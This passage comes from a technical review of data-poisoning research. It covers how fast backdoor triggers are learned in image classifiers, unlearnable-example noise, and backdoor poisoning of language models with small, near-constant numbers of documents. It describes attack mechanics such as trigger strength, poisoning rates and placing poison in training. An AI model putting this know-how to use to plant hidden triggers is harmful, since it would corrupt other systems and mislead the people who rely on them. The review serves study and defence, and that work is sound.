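Growth now accelerates, since a filter that already responds slightly to the trigger gets a larger gradient from it. Solving the equation gives a time of about 1/(ρ · ‖v‖² · g(0)) for the overlap to become large. Random filters start with an overlap of about σ · ‖v‖, where σ is the typical size of the initial weights. The times for the trigger and for the class features are therefore

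T(trigger) ≈ 1/(ρ · σ · ‖v‖³)

T(class) ≈ K/(σ · ‖u‖³)

The network learns the trigger first if ρ · ‖v‖³ is well above ‖u‖³/K. The division by K reflects that the clean images are split among K features, while all the poisoned images share one trigger. If 1% of the images are poisoned and there are ten class features, the trigger has to be more than about 2.2 times as long as a class feature. With a hundred class features, equal length is enough. These numbers are rough because the estimate ignores constants.

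The formal theorem covers only the case in which the network learns the trigger first. For class features of length one, it requires ρ · ‖v‖² to be well above 1/K, which is slightly stricter than the informal condition. Li and Liu prove that the attack works from T(trigger) onwards and that clean accuracy becomes high later. The trigger still dominates after the network has learned both it and the class features, because the falsely labelled images prevent the class features from outgrowing it. The informal formula suggests that weaker triggers are learned late, but the theorem does not establish whether the attack succeeds in that case.

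Some of the assumptions are far from ordinary practice. The trigger must be orthogonal to every class feature, and the poisoned fraction must shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. The number of values in each patch must be much larger than the square of the number of training images. Taken literally, this condition would require patches of more than 100 million values for 10,000 images, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

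Li and Liu checked their predictions on ordinary networks. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell airplanes from birds, using BadNets to poison 5% of the images. In the first five epochs, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and the average gradient of the poisoned images had a larger norm.

They also recorded the epoch after which the attack success rate stayed above 95%, which allows a closer test of the formula. In a small network that learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from fives, they varied one setting at a time:

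| What changed | Epochs until lasting success | Speed-up measured | Speed-up from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| poisoning rate from 2% to 10% (10,000 images) | 18 to 9 | 2 times | 5 times |
| trigger opacity from 50% to 100% (6,000 images) | 25 to 13 | 1.9 times | 8 times |

The last column assumes that halving the opacity halves the trigger's length, which holds here because the background is black. Both changes sped up learning, but by much less than the formula predicts. The formula estimates when the filters begin to respond clearly to the trigger, so part of the gap may come from the extra training needed to go from a clear response to 95% success.

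The formula predicts the effect of dataset size more accurately. It contains the fraction of poisoned images but not their number, so the required number of updates should stay the same when the dataset grows at a fixed poisoning rate. At 10% poison, lasting success took 19 epochs with 4,000 images, 13 with 6,000, 11 with 8,000 and 9 with 10,000, or between 76,000 and 90,000 images processed in every case. But with 2,000 images, the attack reached only 69% success after 80 epochs, or 160,000 images processed. The number of distinct poisoned images therefore matters when it is small, perhaps because the network can memorise the 200 poisoned images one by one.

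### Two stages and orthogonal gradients

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that models learn backdoors quickly, and ask why later training on clean data does not erase them. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and all three backdoors worked within ten epochs, while clean accuracy was still rising. They therefore treat training as two consecutive tasks, first the backdoor task and then the clean task.

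Let θ_b be the parameters at the end of the backdoor stage and θ_c the parameters at the end of the clean stage. Zhang and colleagues assume that the network's output is nearly linear in its parameters between these two points, an approximation from the theory of very wide networks known as the neural tangent kernel. The output on a triggered image x is then

f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

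Their central assumption is that the gradient on a triggered image is orthogonal to the movement of the parameters during the clean stage. The last term is then zero, and the output on triggered images does not change. The theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption. For cases where the two are not exactly orthogonal, they derive an upper limit on the loss that grows with the squared overlap between the gradients of clean and triggered images.

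The two-weight example satisfies this assumption exactly. Clean samples have a trigger feature of zero, so once the attacker's samples are gone, the gradient for w₂ is zero. A penalty on large weights would still shrink w₂ slowly.

To test the two-stage description, Zhang and colleagues trained a network for 10 epochs on data poisoned with the BadNets attack, then for 100 epochs on clean data. The backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered images, and clean accuracy reached 91%. This is good evidence that the backdoor can persist without further poisoned samples, though the test covers only one attack.

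The evidence for orthogonality is weaker. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradients separately over 1,024 clean images and 1,024 triggered images, then measured the angle between the two averages. They count angles of about 70 degrees as roughly orthogonal. The composite attack in the table uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger.

| Attack | Clean accuracy at epoch 10 | Attack success at epoch 10 | Angle at epoch 10 | Angle at epoch 100 |
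|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71% | 100% | 72° | 79° |
| Blend | 78% | 100% | 61° | 73° |
| WaNet | 82% | 95% | 62° | 65° |
| Composite | 82% | 93% | 40° | 43° |

An angle of 72 degrees corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.3, while two random directions in a network with millions of parameters would have a similarity close to zero. The angles are measured between gradients at one moment in training, but the theorem is about the whole movement of the parameters during the clean stage. Judging by their clean accuracy, the networks had already learned most of the clean task by epoch 10, so the two stages overlap heavily.

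Orthogonality also does not explain how fast a network learns a backdoor. The composite backdoor worked on 93% of triggered images by epoch 10 despite its small angle. When Zhang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of a patch attack from 1% to 10% and then 50%, the final angle stayed between 78 and 80 degrees, although the poisoning rate strongly affects learning speed.

Their other property, linearity, means that the neurons carrying the backdoor respond almost in proportion to small input changes. They argue that triggers produce large activations, which fall in the range where common network units are linear, so a flat boundary can separate triggered inputs from the rest. The argument requires a success rate near 100%. On a scale where 1 is perfectly linear, the BadNets patch trigger scored 0.99 at epoch 10 and the striped SIG trigger scored 0.73, even though SIG already worked on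 98% of images. Linearity therefore makes linear models more plausible for patch triggers, but it does not predict how fast those triggers are learned. The theory assumes how the early part of training goes and explains what happens afterwards.

### How strong the trigger must be in a trained model

The product p · a² also matters in end-state theories. If the two-weight model trains to completion with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weights, the trigger's final weight is

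w₂ = p · a/(p · a² + λ)

and its contribution to the output is a · w₂, or p · a²/(p · a² + λ). A trigger with a small product is therefore slow to learn and, under a penalty, weak in the trained model.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, found the same product in linear regression on high-dimensional random data. When the penalty is close to zero, the average output on triggered inputs is 2p · a²/(1 + p · a²), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. The attack success rate of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet followed a similar curve as the poisoning rate increased. But the clean features in their regression model carry no information about the labels, so the trigger never has to override a correct prediction. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* also uses regression models, to predict how poisoning damages clean performance.

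Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, ask how the required trigger strength changes when a model can learn a nonlinear feature. Their model is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w · x + (β/2) · (u · x)² + c

where the vector u is the direction of the nonlinear feature and β sets its influence. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, one for each class. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels to the other. Seddik and Seddik compute the weights that minimise squared loss on unlimited data, so this is purely an end-state theory.

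Without feature learning, β is zero and the model is linear. The poison shifts its weights by an amount proportional to π · α. A triggered test input lies a distance α along that direction, so its output changes by an amount proportional to π · α². With feature learning, u points along the trigger and β grows in proportion to π · α². The squared feature multiplies this by α² again, so the output changes by an amount proportional to π · α⁴. To keep the attack success rate constant as the poisoning rate falls, the trigger strength must grow as

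- π^(−1/2) without feature learning
- π^(−1/4) with feature learning

An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the quadratic neuron. Suppose the clean model is 93% accurate and the attacker wants 90% success. Measured in units of the data's natural spread, their formulas for small poisoning rates give these trigger strengths:

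| Poisoned share of the source class | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so measuring it barely helps to detect the attack. The attack's success rate has a ceiling of about 98.5% in this example, because some noisy inputs stay on the correct side of the decision boundary however strong the trigger is. Feature learning makes that ceiling easier to reach but does not raise it.

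The main idealisation is that u points along the trigger from the start. Seddik and Seddik checked this by training u together with the other weights at a poisoning rate of 10%. The learned u had 95% of the maximum possible overlap with a moderate trigger, but only 64% with one four times as strong. Attack success was still within three percentage points of what the best possible u would achieve, so the idealisation seems reasonable in that setting.

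They also fitted the predicted curves to data sampled from bell-shaped distributions with the same averages and spreads as the images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4. Because the data were synthetic, this agreement is better evidence for the algebra than for the assumptions about images. Their comparison of one neural network trained with and without feature learning is more relevant to real networks. Feature learning lowered the required trigger strength at every poisoning rate tested.

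Seddik and Seddik link their result to the finding that backdooring language models takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the dataset. Their formula does not quite imply this, because it still requires a fixed fraction of poisoned samples for a trigger of fixed strength. The number of poisoned samples would therefore have to grow with the dataset.

### A stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

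All the models so far suggest that an attacker should make the trigger as strong as possible. This conclusion changes if the trigger can be strong in the training data but must be weaker in use, as with a small sticker on a road sign.

Suppose the attacker in the two-weight example can only use a strength of 5 at test time. After training with a = 5 and no penalty, w₂ is 0.2 and the trigger adds 1 to the output, just enough to overcome the −0.99 from the class feature. With a = 10, the model learns the trigger four times as fast, but w₂ is only 0.1, so the trigger adds 0.5 and the attack fails. Samples with a very strong trigger need only a small weight to fit, and they stop producing gradient once fitted.

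A training trigger can also be too weak. With a penalty of λ = 0.04 and p = 0.01, the formula for the trained model gives a final w₂ of 0.20 at training strength a = 1, 0.25 at a = 2 and 0.10 at a = 10. The final w₂ is largest at a = √(λ/p), which is 2 here.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove that such a peak exists for a broad family of linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. They assume two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a number of features that grows in proportion to the number of samples. For squared loss, the weight on the trigger has the form

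A · α/(B + C · α²)

where α is the training trigger strength and A, B and C depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the penalty. This is the same shape as in the two-weight example. For logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, they prove that the weight also peaks at a finite strength and then falls towards zero.

Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. A classifier can fit strongly triggered samples using the trigger alone, so their false labels interfere less with what it learns about the classes. With unlimited data and extremely strong triggers, the trained model approaches one trained only on the clean samples.

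Flynn and colleagues checked these predictions with a ResNet-18 that learned to tell airplanes from automobiles. They poisoned 5% of the training data by adding a 2×2-pixel patch to airplanes and relabelling them as automobiles. They tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5, always tested at a strength of 0.5, trained for 50 epochs, and repeated everything on 25 random splits of the data. The attack success rate rose, peaked and declined, while clean accuracy increased.

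The experiment supports the predicted shape of the curve, but it is less clear that vanishing gradients cause the decline in a deep network. A nonlinear network may learn to recognise specifically a bright patch and ignore a fainter one, which would also make the attack less successful when the training trigger is much stronger than the test trigger. Recording the poisoned samples' gradients in every epoch could help separate the two explanations. The theory can't separate them because it describes only trained models, apart from one result about a single gradient step.

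This result complicates the claim by Li and colleagues in 2021 that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The claim can hold when the attacker uses the same trigger in training and testing. If the test trigger is fixed, a stronger training trigger can speed up fitting but lower the attack success rate.

Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that a trigger of a given strength works best along the direction in which the data vary least, and they saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18. Seddik and Seddik write in their commentary that triggers work better along high-variance directions, but their formula divides the trigger's size by the spread of the data in that direction, which is consistent with Flynn and colleagues' result.

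### Comparing the models with recorded training runs

The path models correctly predict that more poisoned samples and stronger triggers speed up backdoor learning, and that the order of learning can reverse. They don't predict the poisoning rate at which the order reverses on CIFAR-10, because nobody knows the values of s or K for real photographs. The two-weight example shows how a slowly learned backdoor can still become reliable if training lasts long enough.

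Clean-label attacks fit these models poorly. If the attacker in the two-weight example adds the trigger only to correctly labelled samples of class +1, the class feature can fit all the data and the trigger's final weight is zero. With a = 10, the trigger's contribution rises to 0.63 and then falls back to zero, and the loss on the poisoned samples stays below the clean loss. In the Narcissus experiment, however, the poisoned loss stayed above the clean loss and the backdoor still worked after 400 epochs. This may be because an optimised trigger resembles the features of the target class, while the models treat the trigger as unrelated to them.

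The path models also do not cover partial backdoors, whose triggers work only on images from certain classes. In both the two-weight example and Li and Liu's network, the trigger adds the same amount to the output on every image, so it cannot work on airplanes alone. Gradients seem to behave differently in partial attacks. When Zhang and colleagues restricted patch, blended and warping triggers to one source class, the angles between clean and backdoor gradients were only 47 to 53 degrees. This is consistent with the idea that a partial backdoor uses features from the clean task, which would explain why Gao and colleagues' loss curves overlapped. No formula yet gives the speed at which a partial backdoor is learned.

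The two-weight example can capture only some of the effects of augmentation. If random cropping leaves the whole patch visible 31% of the time and removes it otherwise, the trigger's learning rate falls to 31% of its previous value, and the crossover strength rises from 5 to about 9. The example cannot reproduce the late fall in loss on samples that have lost their patch, because two weights cannot memorise those samples as a real network can.

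Clean data can compete with the poison, but in a regression model from *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean samples also strengthens the poison's effect by helping the model separate the trigger from the rest of the task.

Finally, the models represent a trigger only by its direction and length. They therefore treat a small patch and a pattern spread over the whole image alike if both have the same length and are equally distinct from the class features. Liu and colleagues found that in real networks, mutual information changed differently during training for different attacks. A model with a single trigger weight has no internal features in which such differences could appear.

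## Training sets in which every sample is altered

Availability poisoning usually alters every training image, whereas a network trained with the 500 patched bird photographs can still learn the real classes from the 49,500 clean ones. The faint perturbation on each image predicts its correct label, but test images lack it, so a network that relies on it performs at chance, which is about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because the run contains no clean samples, researchers compare it with a run on the original dataset.

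The perturbations come from three main sources:

- Error-minimising noise, the method of Huang and colleagues in *Unlearnable Examples*, lowers the training loss of a network that trains alongside it.
- Error-maximising noise makes a network that has already trained on clean images misclassify each picture. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, showed that such pictures, with their original labels, ruin a new network's training.
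- Synthetic noise is a random pattern, often one for each class, and needs no optimisation against a network.

Small changes to pixel values add up over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, even though the usual limit of 8/255 per value is small compared with the image content. Suppose each class has its own pattern, with +8/255 or −8/255 chosen at random for every value. The dot product of a pattern with itself is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, while its dot product with another class's pattern is zero on average.

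In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) built a linear classifier whose weights were the ten patterns. Without any training, it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly. They also prove that this kind of noise makes a dataset linearly separable with high probability if the images are large enough. But for 50,000 images in ten classes, their bound gives no guarantee for images with fewer than about 250,000 values, so the experiment is better evidence for CIFAR-10.

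### A brief rise in test accuracy

In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered with noise. For about three epochs, accuracy rose on both the training images and the clean test images. Then training accuracy jumped and test accuracy fell sharply. The network apparently learned both the photographs and the noise at first, and later relied almost entirely on the noise.

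A victim who validates on held-out images from the same dataset would miss the fall in accuracy on clean images, because the held-out images contain the noise too. With error-minimising noise, Zhu, Yu and Gao measured 99.99% accuracy on altered validation images and 10.02% on clean ones.

Once the network can fit the labels using the noise, the residuals are small and it learns little more about the photographs. That alone would leave test accuracy flat, so something must also undo what the network has learned.

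Dang and colleagues attribute the fall to the layers nearest the input. They copied the first two blocks of a network trained on clean images into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on altered images. Test accuracy was higher than when they copied and froze the last two blocks instead. They argue that early layers that respond to the noise pass misleading signals to the deeper ones. Part of the gap may instead arise because frozen early blocks supply good features directly, while frozen late blocks receive inputs they weren't trained on.

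This kind of detour can also occur in a model with only one layer. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a single linear layer on an artificial task with 5,000 samples. In their plot, which shows only the main directions of movement, the parameters trained on altered data first approached the optimum and then gradually moved away from it.

### Learning rates too low for clean images

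Zhu, Yu and Gao repeated the comparison with initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. At 0.01 and 0.001, training accuracy on the altered datasets quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy either never rose or rose slightly and then fell back. At 0.0001, the network did not converge on clean CIFAR-10 within 100 epochs, but it reached 100% training accuracy on the altered versions.

This is strong evidence that the noise is easier to learn than the photographs, because the network, the labels and the underlying pictures were the same in both runs. It also fits the two-weight example, where a feature is learned faster when a larger share of samples carry it, since here 100% of the samples carry the noise.

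The lowest learning rate also gave a much higher peak in test accuracy than a rate of 0.01 did. Slower training may lengthen the phase in which the network still uses the photographs. At a high rate, that phase might last only an epoch or two, and testing at the end of each epoch could miss the highest accuracy. The reported peak therefore depends partly on the training settings.

### Faster noise leaves a lower peak

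Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, made 25 altered versions of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on each for 100 epochs. They measured learning speed by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5, an arbitrary threshold that nearly 85% of the versions reached by epoch 10. They also recorded the highest test accuracy at any epoch, which a victim could get by stopping training at that epoch.

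The versions that the network learned faster had lower peaks. Networks similarly learn stronger backdoors faster, although a stronger poison here is one that leads to lower accuracy on clean images. Final accuracy did not predict the peak well, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the highest accuracy that Zhu, Yu and Gao found across their four learning rates for the same kinds of noise.

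| Noise | Final accuracy (2022) | Peak accuracy (2022) | Highest accuracy at any of four learning rates (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coloured blocks, one pattern per class | 11.5% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 19.2% | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| Error-minimising, different for each image | 32.8% | 33.8% | 40.8% |
| Error-maximising, different for each image | 8.2% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
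| Random pixels, one pattern per class | 11.6% | 66.6% | 79.3% |

Training on the error-maximising noise gave the lowest final accuracy of all 25 versions, but a network stopped at epoch 8 reached 57.3%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the attack as seven times less effective at that point, which is the ratio of the accuracy at epoch 8 to the final accuracy. The difference is smaller when measured by accuracy lost. A clean run reaches about 94%, so the attack lowers accuracy by roughly 86 percentage points at the end of training and 37 at epoch 8.

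The correlation between slow learning and high accuracy is imperfect evidence about competition between noise and photographs, because failed attacks produce the same correlation by themselves. Some of the 25 attacks did fail. One that shifted the colours of each image left final accuracy at 87%, so the network presumably learned that dataset much as it would learn clean images, slowly and well.

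The network generally learned block patterns with more blocks faster, but the peak was lowest with 4 or 16 blocks and rose to 44% with 128.

Early stopping is still a useful test, because a high peak in accuracy shows that the network learned to recognise the photographs before it lost the ability. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it a passive defence, since practitioners normally keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy anyway. However, it needs clean validation images, because on altered ones that checkpoint would probably be one that relies on the noise.

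### Noise as a shortcut

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the leading explanation, which is that the perturbations act as shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in realistic use, such as grass in pictures of cows. Using perturbations from four attacks, they trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone. It reached between 91.5% and 100% training accuracy, compared with 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

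The reverse experiment used random perturbations generated to be linearly separable. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached only 13.5% test accuracy, and its accuracy was low throughout training. The attack therefore requires no knowledge of the images or the victim's network.

A test by Zhu, Yu and Gao supports the same account. They added noise made for one class to photographs from another. For seven kinds of noise, the trained network predicted the noise's class at least 99.5% of the time.

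The account also explains why altering only part of a dataset does so little damage. The clean images carry no noise, so the network can fit them only by learning what they show. When Yu and colleagues altered a random 80% of the training images, test accuracy was 86.3%, almost the same as the 86.5% from training on the clean 20% alone. But when they altered every image of a single class, the network had no clean examples of that class to learn from, and accuracy on it fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 94.7%.

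Linear separability is neither sufficient nor necessary for the noise to lower test accuracy. Yu and colleagues had to build their noise from blocks of eight by eight pixels, because noise without the blocks was just as separable but left test accuracy high when they used random cropping and mirroring. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) examined autoregressive noise, in which each pixel value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. A linear classifier reached only 39.6% training accuracy on that noise, less than on clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained with it had 13.8% test accuracy.

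A small convolutional network can separate autoregressive noise, so the account would be better if it defined "easy" relative to the victim's network. The choice of network can make a large difference. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that random pixel noise left a ResNet-18 with 11% final accuracy, while a DenseNet-121 trained on the same data reached 81%.

### Useful features under the noise

Low test accuracy can mean that the network has learned nothing about the photographs, or that its last layer does not use what the other layers have learned. To find out which, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each of 60 epochs and retrained only the last layer of each copy on 5,000 clean images. A network with random weights gets 36.0% this way, so only higher scores are evidence of useful features.

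The best checkpoint reached 70.0% with error-maximising noise, 66.8% with random pixels and 58.7% with autoregressive noise. Error-minimising noise lowered the score much further, to 39.6% when the noise differed for each image and 34.1% when each class had one pattern. Six of the eleven datasets produced scores at least ten points above the random network.

The timing also differed. With random pixels and autoregressive noise, the network learned useful features in the first epochs and lost them later in training. This rules out the strongest version of the shortcut account, in which the network learns only the noise, but is consistent with a weaker one, in which it gradually comes to rely on the noise.

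With error-maximising noise, the features kept improving even while test accuracy fell below 10%. A network that had learned only a meaningless pattern should score about 10% by guessing, so lower accuracy suggests that it was systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues explain that the noise adds real features of other classes. When they relabelled each altered image with the wrong class that the original network predicted for it, a new network learned almost as well as from clean data. Training on error-maximising noise is therefore more like training on consistent false labels than like learning a meaningless pattern.

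### Depth and pretraining

Work from 2026 both strengthens and limits the shortcut account. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) computed perturbations using only a linear classifier, in less than a minute on one graphics processor. Training on the perturbed images reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 12.8%. Deep networks trained on these images, or on several older kinds of altered data, also behaved more like linear models.

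Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that linear classifiers trained on altered CIFAR-10 kept more than 30% test accuracy, while deep networks fell to about 10%. A linear shortcut alone does not explain why the more capable network does worse. Zhu and colleagues propose that the attacks work by reducing the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for altered ones. Deeper networks amplify small changes to the input, so the two sets of features can differ more.

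Across ten kinds of noise, including harmless random noise, larger reductions in mutual information were associated with larger losses of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the shortcut could cause the reduction, because a network that has stopped using the photographs will compute different features when the noise is missing. Zhu, Miao and colleagues also used their theory to design a new attack that lowered accuracy to 9.95%. The attack makes the features of altered images in the same class more alike, which would also create a stronger shortcut, so its success is consistent with both explanations.

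The noise also helps the network only with the task it was made for. On a dataset with several kinds of labels, Ye and colleagues found that altered images remained useful for tasks such as semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to each pixel. A cue for the class of a whole image barely helps the network find the outline of a chair, so it still has to learn from the picture.

Pretraining also weakens the noise. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that the noise spreads through a network trained from scratch, but frozen early layers from a pretrained network suppress most of it. This agrees with the frozen-block experiment of Dang and colleagues. The noise therefore has its large head start mainly when the network must learn edges, textures and shapes at the same time. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes an attack meant to overcome pretraining by tying each perturbation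 to a wrong class, starting with the one the network most easily confuses with the true class.

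## Language models: poisoning measured over training steps

An image classifier usually trains on its whole dataset dozens of times, so researchers can record the loss on each sample after every epoch. A language model spends most of its training in a first stage called pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text and sees most documents about once. Researchers therefore can't follow a poisoned document's loss across epochs and can only compare its loss before and after the single update that uses it.

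*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) tracked individual batches while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens. The probability that the model assigned to a batch's text jumped right after the update on that batch, and much of the gain disappeared over the following steps. The effect of one document therefore fades, and a backdoor has to build up from the effects of many documents. The backdoors planted in the same run worked, so this buildup does happen in practice.

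Researchers who study poisoning in language models plot attack success against training steps or against the number of poisoned samples the model has seen. Within one run, the two are proportional if the poison is spread evenly, but their ratio changes with the poisoning rate. Comparing runs with different rates can therefore show which of the two better predicts attack success.

### The same 250 documents at every model size

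In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset, and ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds.

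The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

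The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges of all the runs overlapped. Models at the same stage had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. With 250 poisoned documents, the largest model trained on about a billion clean tokens between poisoned documents, and the smallest on about 48 million. The longer gaps did not noticeably delay the backdoor.

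Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in these runs, which makes their effects hard to separate. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and this could offset a real dilution of the poison by clean text. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters avoid this problem by varying the amount of text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. The two larger models had no such runs.

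The two-weight example from the section on mathematical models predicts something similar. Its trigger weight depends on the poisoning rate p and the training time t only through their product, which is proportional to the number of poisoned samples seen. After the model has learned the class feature, its prediction on triggered samples flips when

p · t = ln(1/p)/a²

where a is the trigger strength. Cutting the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.01% therefore only doubles the number of poisoned samples needed. The example is much too simple to describe a language model, but it shows how a count can matter more than a share, unlike Seddik and Seddik's trigger-strength scaling, which fixes the share.

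Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a similar test on GPT-3.5-turbo, where the trigger switched the answer to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% success at all three dataset sizes.

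Souly and colleagues also searched for simple formulas that fit these results. In the fine-tuning formulas, the number of poisoned samples needed grew roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. The pre-training formula did not include dataset size. They warn that many other functions would fit the same points, so the exact form means little, and the weak dependence on dataset size is the more reliable finding.

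### Poison concentrated in fewer steps

Because full pre-training is too expensive for testing many variations, Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway checkpoint and added samples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how often poisoned batches appeared and what share of the samples in those batches was poisoned.

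When poisoned batches contained the same share of poisoned samples, the model needed about the same number of poisoned samples whether these batches came at every step or only every fifth step. It needed more poisoned samples when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was, although it needed slightly fewer steps.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on the poison. The one-step influence formula makes this plausible. All the samples in a batch contribute gradients computed at the same parameters, so the hundredth poisoned sample adds a gradient in mostly the same direction as the first. If the samples are spread over successive steps, each gradient reflects what the model learned from the previous ones. Common optimisers for language models also rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so five times as much poison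 in a batch need not produce a step five times as large. The experiments did not separate these explanations.

The amount of earlier clean training made no visible difference to how easily Pythia could be poisoned. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and near the end, and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches.

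In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned samples came at the end, Llama needed more of them after 10,000 examples than after 1,000. Twenty samples were enough when placed at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when placed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suspect that the clean fine-tuning moved the weights to a region where the backdoor is harder to learn. The evidence that a near-constant number of poisoned samples is enough is therefore strongest when they are spread evenly through training.

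The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the learning rate. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was cut to a sixteenth. If the cut had only shrunk each update in proportion, the number would have risen sixteenfold. So neither the number of poisoned samples nor the total distance the parameters move on them fully determines when a backdoor starts to work.

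### When clean data makes the backdoor work

Most of these runs mixed the poison with clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* describes what can happen without clean data. In its experiments, a "student" model learned from the outputs of a "teacher", and both were copies of Qwen3-8B. The researchers told the teacher to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but such lists can still pass on the teacher's habits, an effect known as subliminal learning.

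A student fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered Michael in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A new student trained on the combined set answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German, so the name had become a trigger.

Adding data also adds training steps, and the extra steps might be what causes the rise in German answers. To check this, the researchers trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture required. It still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never produced more than 4% German answers in any run. The researchers ran the step control only for the largest mixture, so extra steps could still contribute to the rise at the intermediate amounts.

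Repetition does not explain the effect either. Students that saw 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists ten times each reached 72% and 77% in two sets of runs. Students that saw ten times as many different lists once each, over almost the same number of steps, reached 84%. At least in this setting, the similarity between the two kinds of training is visible when counting steps but not when counting epochs.

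An image experiment reproduced the effect with a conventional patch. The researchers fine-tuned a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label "7", together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. They then tested it on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch added, a combination absent from training. The network classified 9.8% of these as 7. When the training set also included 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, it classified 60.5% as 7. Every run had 1,500 steps, so the network saw each poisoned digit about 38 times without the clean digits and about 8 times with them.

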